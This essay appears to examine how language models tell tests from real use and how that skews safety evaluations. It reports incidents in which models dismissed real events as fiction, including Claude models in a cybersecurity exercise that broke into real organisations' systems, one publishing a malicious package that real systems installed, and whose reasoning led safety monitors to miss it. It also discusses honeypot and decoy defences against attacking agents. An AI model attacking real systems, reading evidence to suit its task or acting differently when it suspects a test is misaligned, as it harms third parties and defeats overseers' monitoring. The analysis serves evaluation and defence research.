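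Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 50% of real uses for tests, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.8%, but the rate in real use will be 3%. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model may be more willing to do something harmful when it thinks nobody real is affected. If the 1% and 5% were swapped, testers would measure 4.2%, and the rate in real use would still be 3%.

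The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same in both. Li and colleagues' scores address only the first condition. They measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models think about it unprompted or act on it. They recommend publishing a benchmark's recognisability next to its results. This seems right, although a highly recognisable benchmark could still give accurate results for a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

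### Real events that models took for fiction

Soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the model that the year was 2025. It "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it", he wrote in a thread quoted by The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. When he showed it news articles and images, it dismissed them as fabrications. According to Storyboard18, he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool, and once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines and accepted the date.

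The model's doubt was partly reasonable. Karpathy, whom it suspected, supplied both the claim and the articles, so the articles added little evidence. Search gave it a source he didn't control. Its real mistake was its initial assumption about the date. People only use a model after its training data ends, so it should have expected a date later than anything in the data.

However, search doesn't always settle the matter. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, describes asking Gemini 3.0 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning called the news it had found a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In other conversations the account describes, the model treated search results as simulated and took the current date in its prompt as further evidence of a test. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but first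 put a lot of effort into treating the present as a hypothetical. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports similar behavior when the model edited a newsletter about recent events in AI. The model treated the newsletter as fiction, partly because it didn't accept that GPT-5 existed.

In these conversations the doubt mostly wasted time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes some exercises in which it did far more harm. The people running the exercises told Claude models in the prompts that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Authentication would not have exposed the false statement, because it really did come from the people running the exercises.

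One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, considered publishing a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. It reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. But it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the computers showed the year as 2026. It took both as evidence that someone had staged the environment, though the certificates and the date were genuine. It published the package, and 15 real systems installed it. When automated scanners began installing it, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

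Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to false beliefs of this kind. In a later assessment, it withdrew much of that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said it believed. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool outputs one at a time without the history, were much more likely to read them as coming from real systems. When reruns made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more possible harm but behaved almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it carry on with the task. So the model treated real systems as invented, but it may not have been honestly mistaken.

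Another model, an internal research prototype, did investigate. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a full replica. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real thing, so no test from inside could rule it out, just as no detector can catch a perfect illusory attack. The sensible objection is that hardly anyone could build one. The model eventually noticed that a system it had broken into sat in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, and it stopped. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. (Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack.)

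Even sincere doubt wouldn't have justified publishing the package. Suppose attacking real systems does 1,000 times as much harm as winning the exercise does good. The model should then hold back unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the systems are fake. Tan and colleagues' controller applies a stricter version of this rule, taking only actions that are safe in every plausible state. Several times, when Mythos 5 saw signs that it was really online, it remarked that its plan would succeed either way, when it should have asked whether the plan would be acceptable if the systems were real.

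The model's doubts also misled the software monitoring it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, but these monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Such monitors need evidence, independent of the model's reasoning, about whether the systems are real.

### Decoys for attacking agents

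Defenders can forge observations too. A *honeypot* is a fake system meant to attract intruders, and a *canary* is a fake file or password that raises an alarm when someone opens or uses it. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, adapted these ideas to attackers that run on language models, using misdirection to hide valuable systems and loops to trap agents. The circle of fake papers in the POTEMKIN tests works the same way, with the roles of attacker and defender reversed.

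The largest recent trials come from Tracebit, a security company that sells such decoys. In October 2026 it tested nine techniques on seven models attacking a simulated company in Amazon's cloud, with a two-hour limit. *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the decoys cut attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. These are headline figures from a vendor's tests of its own kind of product, and 91% was the largest reduction. Tracebit did use a proper baseline, running each technique ten times on each model and comparing the results with runs that had the same prompt and time limit but no new decoys.

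Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes a fake security report that labelled the company's real systems as canaries. Some agents believed the report over their own true observations and gave up early, leaving alone systems they could have broken into. Because these agents were attackers, their mistake was good for everyone else.

The decoys didn't work equally well on every model. OpenAI's Astra took nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives when it faced all nine techniques together. But with the fake report alone, it reached its first objective sooner than without it. Another model, GLM, worked out that one decoy would serve pages forever. The whole company was also fake, and Tracebit mentions that agents sometimes noticed this during the trials' development. An agent that suspects it is in an exercise may take more risks with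 decoys than it would in a real break-in, or fewer.

An agent that gets better at detecting forgeries will also get better at detecting those that defenders plant to mislead intruders, because the skill doesn't depend on who wrote the forgery or why. To detect a forged upload notice, an agent has to ask whether a genuine service would have sent it and whether anything outside the email supports it. An intruder can ask the same questions about a security report that declares every valuable system a trap.

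Defenders still have some advantages. They control most of what an intruder sees inside their network, which puts them close to the position of the perfect illusory attacker, and even an intruder who isn't fooled has to spend time checking. Defenders can also give their own agents information an intruder lacks, such as a list of the decoys or the keys for verifying internal messages, so those agents don't need to be better than the intruder at spotting fakes.

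People testing a model's behaviour can't use that solution, because they can't tell the model which situations are tests. Tracebit notes that Google DeepMind has proposed honeypots for detecting misaligned agents, and these too work only if the agent believes they are real. Training an agent to notice forged emails may therefore make it harder to test. The tests would remain informative if the agent behaved the same way whether or not it believed its surroundings were real, but testers couldn't establish that using only tests the agent recognises.
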